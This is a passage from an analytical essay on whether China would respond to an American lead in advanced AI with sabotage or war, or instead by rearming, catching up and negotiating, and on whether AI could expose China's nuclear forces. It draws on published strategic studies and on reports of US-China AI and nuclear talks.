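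In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes the most detailed case that neither country will be able to judge the other's AI progress accurately. Foreign governments can count chips and data centres, but the decisive advance might be a new algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Progress might also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and it is spread across many companies and sites. Spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because information that shows how close a rival is to superintelligence may also help the spying country catch up.

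Beijing might miss an American breakthrough and do nothing until it was too late, or it might mistake an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project and attack for no reason. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each government expects an attack as it nears success and therefore considers attacking first. Poor visibility therefore makes a successful, well-timed Chinese intervention less likely, but it could make a mistaken one more likely.

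Arnold thinks China has the easier job of the two, since security at Western laboratories is so lax. But access to a laboratory does not guarantee an accurate judgment of its AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a leading American company crossed a performance threshold that it said represented AGI. The participants had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, and they stressed that Washington needed to understand frontier AI better at home as well as abroad. A Chinese analyst with a stolen copy of the company's test results would also have to judge whether its claims were true.

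Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defence of their policy, but it does not help predict when China would act, or against what.

### Defeat or war

Chinese leaders would escalate only if they saw American dominance as bad enough to justify a serious risk of war. The simplest reason they might, given by Delaney, is that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as threats, and a promise to leave China alone would be hard to enforce once Washington had nothing to fear. Some Americans have given them more reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". The Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to see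 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed, as a good precedent.

The starkest account of this choice is an essay that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published in January 2026. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is dangerous but fear a rival's AGI even more. Both keep racing because they see defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than catastrophe. The essay says this creates an incentive for "preemption", by which it means releasing an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the rival can release its own. It supports the prediction that Beijing would take terrible risks to avoid losing. The risk it describes is a reckless launch of China's own AGI, and it gives no reason to expect a missile strike.

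How much risk of nuclear war an attack could justify depends on several guesses. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that an American lead would destroy their power, and that an attack would halve that chance. If they think nuclear war is exactly as bad as losing power, the attack makes sense so long as it adds less than a 25 per cent risk of nuclear war. If they think nuclear war is five times worse, the limit falls to 5 per cent. If they also expect to catch up, and so put the original chance of losing power at only 10 per cent, the limit falls to 1 per cent. The prediction is most plausible if Chinese leaders are very pessimistic about falling behind in AI and fairly confident that they could keep a war limited.

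Fear of retaliation is a strong reason to doubt that Beijing would be so optimistic. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. He adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the military, so an attack on it might look more aggressive to Washington than China intended. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage a large attack on American infrastructure. He finds it much harder to say what would deter a small attack that China expected to conceal.

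Mueller also offers the best historical argument for the prediction. In 1941 Japan started a disastrous war partly out of strategic desperation, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race would feel the same. But Japan's enemies did not yet have nuclear weapons. Mueller also says China's leaders might not want to stop American progress. They might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what they could, and put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

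Katzke and Futerman support the prediction with a war game about a race to superintelligence, in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war. The game shows that intelligent people can conclude that they should attack, but the players were not risking their own cities. Katzke and Futerman do not quote a Chinese leader or strategist weighing defeat in AI against nuclear war, and neither do Delaney or Hendrycks and Khoja. Delaney says his essay draws mainly on the MAIM paper, critics at three American organisations, and the reply to those critics.

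A weaker nuclear power could also respond without attacking anyone. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in their Lawfare essay *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that a country afraid of being disarmed would take dangerous measures to keep its arsenal usable. It might let more people order a launch, in case the leader was killed, or build a "dead hand" system that fired automatically unless someone kept cancelling it. It might also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping fear of nuclear winter would deter its enemies.

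Goldstein and Salib say these steps would greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. This is a kind of escalation, but the danger comes from a country's own weapons rather than from an attack on the leading AI country's laboratories. They cite no Chinese source, and their example of a country that might delegate launch authority is the United States. China would have to change more than most nuclear states, because a dead hand is useless while the warheads are in storage.

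### Stopping an American project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is easy to sabotage. The data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a company cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, because that supply depends on so few firms. Many of those chips come from factories in Taiwan, which are far easier targets for China than anything in the United States. An attack on those factories would probably mean a war over Taiwan. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres in America would seem less outlandish if that war had already begun for other reasons.

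China could delay a single American AI project more easily than it could stop American AI development as a whole. Mueller points out that American AI is large and varied, and that crippling it by force would take more than a few small attacks. Companies could spread training across many sites or move some of it into hardened underground centres. Delaney counters that computing power is still very concentrated. China might also plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which could stop Washington from trusting the model with military work.

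Even a real ability to sabotage might not deter the United States. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues object that a country that gives up its AI programme loses roughly as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project takes money and time, so threats would slow the leader down anyway. They add that a government determined to continue would at least have shown its rivals what it intended.

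*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that Washington make its AI industry more resilient, whoever is ahead. If that worked, China would have less to gain from an attack. But the transition could be dangerous, because a Chinese government already considering sabotage might see a last chance to act before the data centres became too hard to hit.

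### When to act

While American AI is still ordinary, Beijing has no reason to risk a war by attacking it. Once the United States has the weapons that Hendrycks and Khoja imagine, an attack may be hopeless. Chinese leaders would have to decide at some point in between that the United States had crossed a red line.

Delaney doubts that there is a clear line that would trigger escalation. Americans could gradually add computing power and enlarge their training runs, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the line, and say disruption would clearly be justified once a large fleet of AI systems was designing the next generation without human help. But that would happen inside a company's computers, and the building would look much the same from outside. Automation can also increase gradually, from AI that helps researchers to AI that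 replaces them.

They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. A Chinese government could begin with small acts of sabotage to warn Washington and leave time to negotiate. This is plausible if the race is slow enough. The researcher David Abecassis thinks recursion might take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. None of these authors quotes a Chinese official or strategist on where Beijing would draw the line.

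The prediction holds only if AI advances at a moderate speed. China would have no time to act in a very fast takeoff, and in a slow one it could probably keep up and would have no need to escalate. Katzke and Futerman find a similar tension in espionage. If Chinese spies can get inside American laboratories, China may be able to steal enough to stay close, but if they cannot, China may have more reason to use force and know less about when to use it. Delaney warns that a stolen model might not be enough because China has less computing power to run it.

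### Delaney's estimate

Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone developed superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would stop being a great power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

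The last figure is about American behaviour. The chance that China acts is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and the chance that China acts and Washington does not back down is 17 per cent. The first row of the table is Delaney's, and the other rows show how the results move when one figure changes.

| China expects disempowerment | China then acts | Washington then yields | Overall chance that China acts | China acts, Washington yields | China acts, Washington does not |
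|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 60% | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| 35% | 60% | 60% | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| 70% | 20% | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| 70% | 60% | 20% | 42% | 8% | 34% |

The headline figure is a poor guide to danger. In the bottom row, a more stubborn Washington cuts it from 25 to 8 per cent but doubles the chance of a confrontation in which neither side backs down. In practice the figures would probably move together, since Delaney notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back.

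The 42 per cent figure covers everything from hacking to nuclear strikes, and Delaney thinks hacking is far more likely, so it should not be read as the chance of a war. If nine in ten of those cases involved only hacking and untraceable sabotage, the chance of anything worse would be about 4 per cent. His definition leaves out attacks that fail to cause a six-month delay, so the chance that China at least tries something should be higher than 42 per cent. The estimate also assumes that the United States is on course to build superintelligence alone, so it does not apply if China stays close behind.

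Delaney calls these figures his credences, and he has no record of similar cases to calculate them from. The 70 per cent looks high for Chinese leaders today, given how few Chinese authors write about AGI as a race that the loser might not survive.

### Who would be more likely to attack

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach the less alarming conclusion that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider how large and sudden a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, the researchers think war is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages,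 particularly if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

On this account, the risk of escalation depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Clark warns that telling governments how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Mueller advises the United States, as the leader in AI, not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. Chinese analysts already draw some of their fears about nuclear weapons and AI from American studies, and they could come to fear AGI's military potential in the same way.

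Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A country that already had AGI would know what it could do, while a country that was behind would have to rely on a forecast. If the United States got AGI first, a preventive attack by the United States on China would be more likely than one by China on the United States.

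## The expectation that Beijing would rearm, catch up and negotiate

Instead of attacking American AI, Chinese leaders who feared it could protect their missiles better, improve China's own AI and press Washington to accept rules. Chinese authors who give advice mostly recommend some mixture of these measures, which makes this course the main alternative to the forecast of escalation. This expectation requires only that Chinese leaders see the measures as a better way to stay safe than provoking a country with about six times as many nuclear warheads, not that they be peaceful or trusting.

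### What Chinese authors advise

Ding and Jiang fear that AI could tempt the United States into a nuclear first strike, and their first recommendations concern military AI. They suggest that "intelligence power" (智权) may come to decide wars, as control of the land or the sea once did. They think better theory could help the PLA "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车), a common Chinese phrase for passing a rival while conditions are changing. To make up for China's inferiority in weapons, they call for better chips, networks and algorithms, and for AI that coordinates drones and shares information between units.

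Their advice on warning and command is only two sentences long. They write that better systems would give leaders more time to decide and more accurate information, making accidental war less likely.

They do not recommend more mobile or better-hidden missiles, because they describe that work as already under way. Their examples are the DF-41, a mobile missile that can carry several warheads, and the DF-17, a hypersonic missile that their source calls conventional. In the same passage they say China is developing new kinds of forces to weaken its opponent's nuclear surveillance, command and strike capabilities. They mention progress in submarine detection, drones, electronic warfare and lasers.

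This is close to what they accuse the United States of doing. They don't say whether China would use such weapons only after an American attack or earlier in a war. China's no-first-use pledge doesn't answer that question, because it covers only nuclear weapons. So even Chinese authors who favour talks are not recommending a purely defensive build-up.

Their proposed international rules would require a person to approve every key nuclear decision and would keep immature technology out of weapons. They also want crews trained to notice small accidents before they grow, and companies involved in writing the rules. They would like Beijing and Washington to promise not to attack each other's nuclear AI systems and to give advance notice of sensitive operations.

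Ding and Jiang say openly that they want China to lead this effort partly to restrain America's pursuit of "absolute" military superiority. American negotiators would have reason to be wary, but the proposal could serve China's interests and still be worth accepting, because both countries would benefit from fewer false alarms.

Jiang Tianjiao, the second author, goes into more detail in his 2026 essay for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. He wants both countries to rule out cyberattacks and data poisoning against AI in each other's nuclear command systems. He admits that such a ban would be hard to define, because the networks may include equipment that is civilian or also serves conventional forces. He also proposes banning uncrewed craft from carrying nuclear weapons, first in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea and eventually everywhere.

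On pre-emption, Jiang writes that some experts believe AI favours the attacker so strongly that a sudden strike could paralyse all retaliation, so whoever strikes first wins. He does not name these experts, but Rong and Hu's sentence in PLA Daily about striking first follows similar logic. Jiang asks whether both countries could accept this way of thinking, and clearly hopes they will not. He argues that ordinary nuclear deterrence will keep working as long as each country can still retaliate.

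Nine of the Chinese works discussed so far advise China on how to respond to military AI, AGI or American strategy. Five recommend stronger forces or networks: Ding and Jiang's article, Ge's on "assured destruction", Rong and Hu's on AGI, the 2021 article on spare networks in the *Journal of Intelligence*, and Hu Xijin's post. Ding and Jiang's article also recommends international rules or talks, as do four others: Jiang's own essay and those by Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Qi Haotian in the Tsinghua collection of June 2026. None of the nine recommends striking American missiles or AI projects first.

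The five works that support talks make that support look broader than it is, since they all come from Jiang or from a single collection that grew out of meetings with Americans. The absence of any call for a nuclear first strike is not very informative, because such a call would contradict China's official policy of no first use. It is more informative that none of the nine proposes sabotaging American data centres, since such a proposal would not contradict that policy.

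### Staying close behind

A country that stays close behind its rival in AI has less reason to attack. Suppose each government needs two years to turn a new AI system into weapons that threaten the other's missiles. If China gets the system six months after the United States, the Americans will have those weapons to themselves for six months. In that time they would have to build enough of them, come to trust them, and decide to use them against a nuclear power. If China is three years behind, the Americans would have three years to do this. In either case, China could spend the two years before the American weapons are ready digging tunnels and building decoys, which do not require AGI.

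Attacking would also make it harder for China to catch up. Chinese companies learn from American research and buy some American chips, and a war would probably end both. If Beijing expects to close the gap anyway, it would be risking a great deal to remove a temporary disadvantage.

Ding and Jiang recommend catching up for military reasons and do not compare it with attacking American laboratories. That comparison is an inference from the general theory of preventive war. It is weaker if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because a gap of a few months could then represent years of research. Burdette and Demelash find that a country is more willing to attack to keep a monopoly than to break one, which suggests that the United States might be more likely to attack if China were about to catch up.

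People who doubt that the United States could gain a decisive lead usually argue that American and Chinese AI are only months apart. If they are right, and progress stays fairly steady, China is already close enough that an attack would make little sense.

Comparing public models may understate the gap, though, because it leaves out any stronger models that laboratories have not released. If a company's best internal model is four months ahead of the one it sells, a Chinese model that trails the public version by three months is seven months behind the internal one. Chinese companies may also be holding back better models, which would narrow the gap, but outsiders cannot reliably measure either effect.

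Computing power is a bigger problem for China. A Chinese company with a model as good as an American one but a tenth of the computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed. Benchmarks would not measure this difference, but it could matter a great deal if the copies were doing AI research or searching satellite images for submarines in port.

The two governments are also least willing to compromise on chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved after the presidents met in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) adds that Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the meeting. If China does fall badly behind, the cause is more likely to be a lack of chips than a lack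 of ideas. Such a gap would open slowly and visibly, so Beijing would have years to respond by other means, but its resentment could also grow in that time.

### The 2024 promise and the 2025 white paper

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a summit in Peru, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people and not AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

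This was a political promise, not a treaty. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era*, point out that it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has been open about its use of AI in early warning, planning and communications. In October 2025, they thought further steps were unlikely in the short term. They have been right so far about nuclear command, although the two governments have since begun to talk about AI in general.

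China published its white paper on arms control a month later, on 27 November 2025. According to Jiang's summary, China says in the paper that better missile defences and military uses of space, cyberspace and AI are "bringing new shocks to global strategic stability". China blames certain countries' unilateral behaviour more than the technologies themselves. It also objects to the use of commercial satellites to intervene in other countries' wars, a complaint that Jiang connects with Starlink, the American satellite internet network.

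The white paper shows that Beijing sees AI as part of a wider shift in the balance between attack and defence, much as Ding and Jiang do. Beijing's public response is to call for international rules, and it doesn't offer in the paper to limit its own arsenal. China has traditionally said it will join the United States and Russia in arms control only after they make deep cuts.

Two of the Tsinghua essays propose ways to build on the 2024 promise. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao suggests getting Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, then extending it to other powerful strategic weapons. He wants experts to review nuclear operations step by step to identify where AI is dangerous. He calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" and says both countries should also consider AI's benefits. He warns against rushing into detailed military talks because neither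 government is ready to reveal much about its nuclear forces.

Qi Haotian makes a more practical proposal for a direct line for incidents that involve AI, with the narrow task of finding out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, faked or spreading. Officials would leave blame for later and exchange a short standard message giving the time, the sector affected, how sure they were about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and what they were doing to contain the problem.

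Such a line might help, judging by the Cold War. Dong Ting, another contributor, writes that during the Cuban missile crisis one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took almost 12 hours to receive and decode. The two governments set up their hotline the following year. She notes that it settled none of their basic disputes but sometimes gave leaders a few more hours. A Chinese officer with a strange reading on a warning screen would probably have only minutes, so a modern line would have to work much faster.

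### The talks of 2026

In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI. The two governments held the first round in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards the governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the leaders finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement.

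The White House called the new talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. The American title is therefore no evidence that Beijing is negotiating about machines far cleverer than people, or that it fears losing a race to build them.

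The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plan in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they would continue to compete. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

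Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety so that AI "always remains under human control". Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance says they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Xinhua's account does not mention any, so the agreement may have been vague or the report mistaken. Xinhua also reports a plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which here covers trade, drugs and Taiwan as well as weapons.

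Both governments have run these talks largely through trade officials. That probably made the talks easier to start, since trade negotiators already met regularly and nobody had to discuss missiles. It also means that these officials have little say over nuclear forces. An incident channel might help the two governments deal with a runaway program or a suspicious cyberattack, but it would not make China's mobile missile launchers harder to find.

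Nuclear weapons came up separately in Shenzhen, when Vladimir Putin joined the other two presidents. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits. Xi repeated that the world should eventually abolish nuclear weapons, but not the demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts before China takes part.

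It is too early to tell whether Xi has dropped the condition. That same morning Trump told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do for me". If he described the offer accurately, it would cut the American stockpile to about 1,700 warheads. That would be a large concession, but the United States would still have nearly three times as many warheads as China, so the offer might be more serious than it sounds.

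There are good reasons for doubt. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason than the others to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told AP that more was needed than "diplomatic theater". *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) argues that the three governments have contradictory aims. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

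Chinese experts disagree about how much unofficial talks achieve. Qi says talks on military AI have had "tangible policy impact". Jiang recalls that a 2021 joint Chinese and American report on cyberattacks and nuclear command had no effect on what the two governments agreed.

Chinese officials do keep asking for rules, however. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, collects statements from 2017 onwards. In July 2026, for example, Xi called for constant work to "forestall loss of control" of AI. MIRI chose the statements because they were encouraging, and a country that is behind has little to lose by calling for rules, since they might slow the leader more. But most of the statements are about AI escaping human control or countries competing recklessly, and none describes an American lead as something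 China would have to stop by force.

### Whether rearming makes war more likely

Even if Beijing never attacks an American laboratory, more missiles, faster warning and more military AI in China would alarm the United States, which would probably respond in kind. Qi describes the result as a contest in which both countries "win the race but lose security". He thinks it could be worse than the usual spiral of mutual fear, because each country hopes that AI will shift the balance in its favour, not just help it keep what it has.

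The weapons make intentions hard to read. Ding and Jiang point out that a drone can be used for surveillance or attack, and that an AI-assisted missile defence might also support launch on warning. American planners would face the same difficulty with Chinese submarine hunters and anti-satellite lasers. China might want these to protect its own deterrent, but they could also threaten America's.

Faster warning also has risks. Mennesson and Harjani warn that an AI system might mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack. Ding and Jiang want China to improve its warning systems and also to persuade nuclear powers to give up launch on warning. These aims conflict, because good sensors make launch on warning both possible and more tempting. Ding and Jiang do not say whether China would give up its own early warning counterstrike.

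They would reply that better warning gives leaders time. If AI cut the time needed to confirm an attack from 15 minutes to 5, leaders could spend the extra ten minutes checking the alarm and calling Washington. Military planners could instead use that time to make sure that China's missiles launch before the enemy's arrive. The software is the same in both cases, so the effect on the risk of war depends on the orders given to China's missile crews.

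Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see no first use as the best protection here. A government that will only retaliate needs a simpler command system and is under less pressure to decide quickly. But it can wait only if it believes that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. On this view, rearmament could make nuclear war less likely, because leaders who expect dozens of missiles to survive would be freer to ignore a doubtful alarm than leaders who expect only two or three to.

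This is a good argument for mobile launchers and quieter submarines, which survive by being hard to find, but a weaker one for silos. Silo locations are known, so their missiles are the ones China would most want to fire before an attack landed. China is building both kinds of force, so the danger depends partly on which its leaders rely on in a crisis. The new three-way nuclear dialogue would be a natural place to discuss this, if Beijing were willing to talk about when it would launch.

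## Whether AI could find and destroy enough of China's forces

China's ability to retaliate was doubtful long before AI could read satellite images. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's forces against a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found retaliation "far from assured" in every case and concluded that China must set a very low standard for what deters. Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls this standard "first strike uncertainty". An enemy must never be confident that it can destroy all of China's nuclear forces, and its doubt must be large enough to matter.

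So AI would add to a risk that China has lived with for decades. China's force is also much larger now than any that Wu modelled. To disarm it, an attacker would have to destroy the silos, hit the mobile launchers and submarines before their crews could fire, and then shoot down any missiles that were launched. AI helps with some of these steps far more than with others.

### Silos

The best-known argument that technology is making nuclear forces more vulnerable comes from the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who summarised it in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). Governments have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and keeping many of them. Lieber and Press argue that missiles are now accurate enough to destroy hardened weapons, that better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and that cuts to arsenals since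 the Cold War have left attackers with fewer targets.

Their evidence is strongest on hardening. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent, because submarine navigation and missile guidance had improved. If the United States fired one 2017 warhead at each of China's 320 new silos, about 32 silos would survive on average. If it fired two at each silo, and their chances of success were independent, about 3 would survive, compared with about 265 if it used 1985 warheads.

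AI would add little to an attack on the silos, though it might reduce the number of warheads needed by identifying which silos are full, for example from the traffic around them. Kristensen's team assigns only 150 warheads to the 320 silos. Hitting every silo with two warheads would take 640, more than a third of what the United States has ready for use. An attacker who knew which 150 silos to hit could use 300.

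All these figures apply only if the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. If China launched on warning, the missiles would already have left.

### Mobile launchers

*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li Bin, 2007) gives an unusually detailed calculation of what it would take to destroy China's missile trucks. Li assumed that China had about 20 of them and no effective warning system. He first supposed that when the United States fired, it knew where every truck was. A missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away would take 14 minutes to arrive, and by then a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere on the roads within about 9 kilometres. The attacker would have to cover all of those roads.

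The number of warheads this takes is

n = dπ(vt)² / 2r

where d is the length of road per square kilometre, v is the truck's speed, t is the time it has been moving, and r is the distance at which a warhead destroys it. Li used China's average road density of 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre and a radius of 2.875 kilometres for a 100-kiloton warhead. At 40 kilometres an hour, the attacker needs 8 warheads for each truck, or 16 where the roads are very dense. At 20 kilometres an hour it needs only 2 to 4.

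Li concluded that mobility alone could not save 20 trucks. Attacking them with even 16 warheads each would take 320, and the United States had 1,632 of that type on its submarines. But China now has 132 trucks for intercontinental missiles. Attacking them would take 1,056 warheads at 8 per truck, or 2,112 at 16 per truck, which is more than the United States has ready for all purposes. The growth of China's truck force has therefore changed Li's first result, so long as the trucks are out of their garrisons and moving.

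AI matters in this formula because it can shorten t, the truck's head start. The head start begins when a satellite takes the picture, and analysts then have to find the truck in it and send the location to whoever will fire. If that takes half an hour, the attacker needs about 80 warheads for a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour on average roads. If software cuts the delay to five minutes, the attacker needs about 15, but software can't remove the 14 minutes of flight.

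Horowitz (2026) makes a similar argument without calculations in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Locating a launcher once is not enough, because the attacker has to track all the launchers at once across a large country, pass on their locations and strike before they move. He thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

Li's second calculation was about finding the trucks. He suggested that China should occasionally move a few missiles in peacetime, without their warheads and preferably under cloud, and hide them somewhere new. He then asked whether a planned American system of 21 radar satellites could follow them. The radar would detect movement towards or away from the satellite, and each satellite would watch a given spot for about 13 minutes before the next took over.

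The system had many gaps. On a road beside three-storey buildings, a satellite had less than a one in four chance of seeing the truck, and on a road lined with trees it had almost none. When a truck turned across the radar's line of sight, the radar lost it for 36 to 100 seconds. If this happened at a busy junction, the radar might pick up the wrong vehicle afterwards. A cover with flat, angled sides could also reduce the truck's radar reflection. Cutting the reflection to a fiftieth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to about 200.

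Modern AI would help track a truck through the junction by comparing the size, speed and movement patterns of the vehicles that came out. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that images of launchers from Beijing's parades could help train such software, and that AI could dramatically shrink the search area. But software can't find a truck that trees hide from every sensor. More satellites looking from more angles would help, and the United States is building more.

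Lieber and Press note that much has changed since 1991, when the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but they still call finding mobile forces a "major challenge". MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, thinks scholars underrate the difficulty because they assume the defender will operate its launchers badly. He argues that simple changes in how crews move and hide can keep mobile missiles safe today, and that technical countermeasures could do so for some time to come. Some of these countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, are very cheap.

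How much AI would help an attacker find China's mobile missile launchers depends largely on whether they have left their garrisons. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, where they are fixed targets. A surprise attack would need little AI to find them. AI would make the most difference in a crisis, after China had dispersed its launchers, but by then its leaders would be expecting an attack.

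### Submarines

AI could combine signals that are too faint to interpret from any single sensor. As Winter-Levy described it to 80,000 Hours, software would merge sonar data, readings of how a submarine's steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar images of its wake on the surface. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the software found.

He listed several reasons to doubt that this would work. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Submarines are getting quieter and the oceans noisier. Drones have limited endurance, and a navy can confuse listeners by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cited the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years.

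Most of these reasons apply better to American submarines than to Chinese ones. During parts of the Cold War, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to Lieber and Press, during some periods it trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. China has only six missile submarines, and they have both weaknesses today.

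In the exchange of letters *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. They may well be right, but their objection has little bearing on China's missile submarines, which are louder and based on one island.

Horowitz nevertheless doubts that chokepoints make the search easy. He thinks that even finding British and Chinese submarines would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. Pimpale is more optimistic about satellites, but he thinks they would reveal a submarine only briefly and that drones would then have to track it.

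Better AI would probably expose China's submarines more than any other part of its nuclear force, but an attacker who found five of the six submarines could still face 12 missiles from the sixth.

### Command systems

An attacker who could stop the order to launch would not have to find every launcher. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI does not change that, though it might help an attacker track mobile or airborne command posts. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider hacking the most plausible way for AI to matter, but also the hardest to assess.

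A hacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, which risks discovery. The hacker also couldn't test the malicious software on the real system, because a test might look like the start of an attack. The hacker could test it on a model, but the model would be only as accurate as the hacker's knowledge of the system, and governments guard those details closely. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be more likely to delay retaliation than prevent it.

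Delaying China's launch order might give an attacker enough time to destroy its missiles in their silos. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. The flight might take longer because China's silos are so far inland, but leaders would still have little time to spare, and a few minutes of confusion could use it up.

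China may be more exposed to this kind of attack than the United States. Wu says in *Merits of Uncertainty* that China has put political control of its weapons ahead of survivability. Chinese crews have to receive warheads as well as orders, so an attacker would have more messages and movements to disrupt.

### How many missiles would get through

Suppose China has 50 launchers and an attacker destroys each with a probability of 0.95. On average 2.5 survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. The table shows how these figures change with more launchers, a better attack, and a missile defence that stops each surviving missile with a probability of 0.8. It assumes one warhead per missile.

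| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 1 in 28,000 | 13% |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% | 67% |

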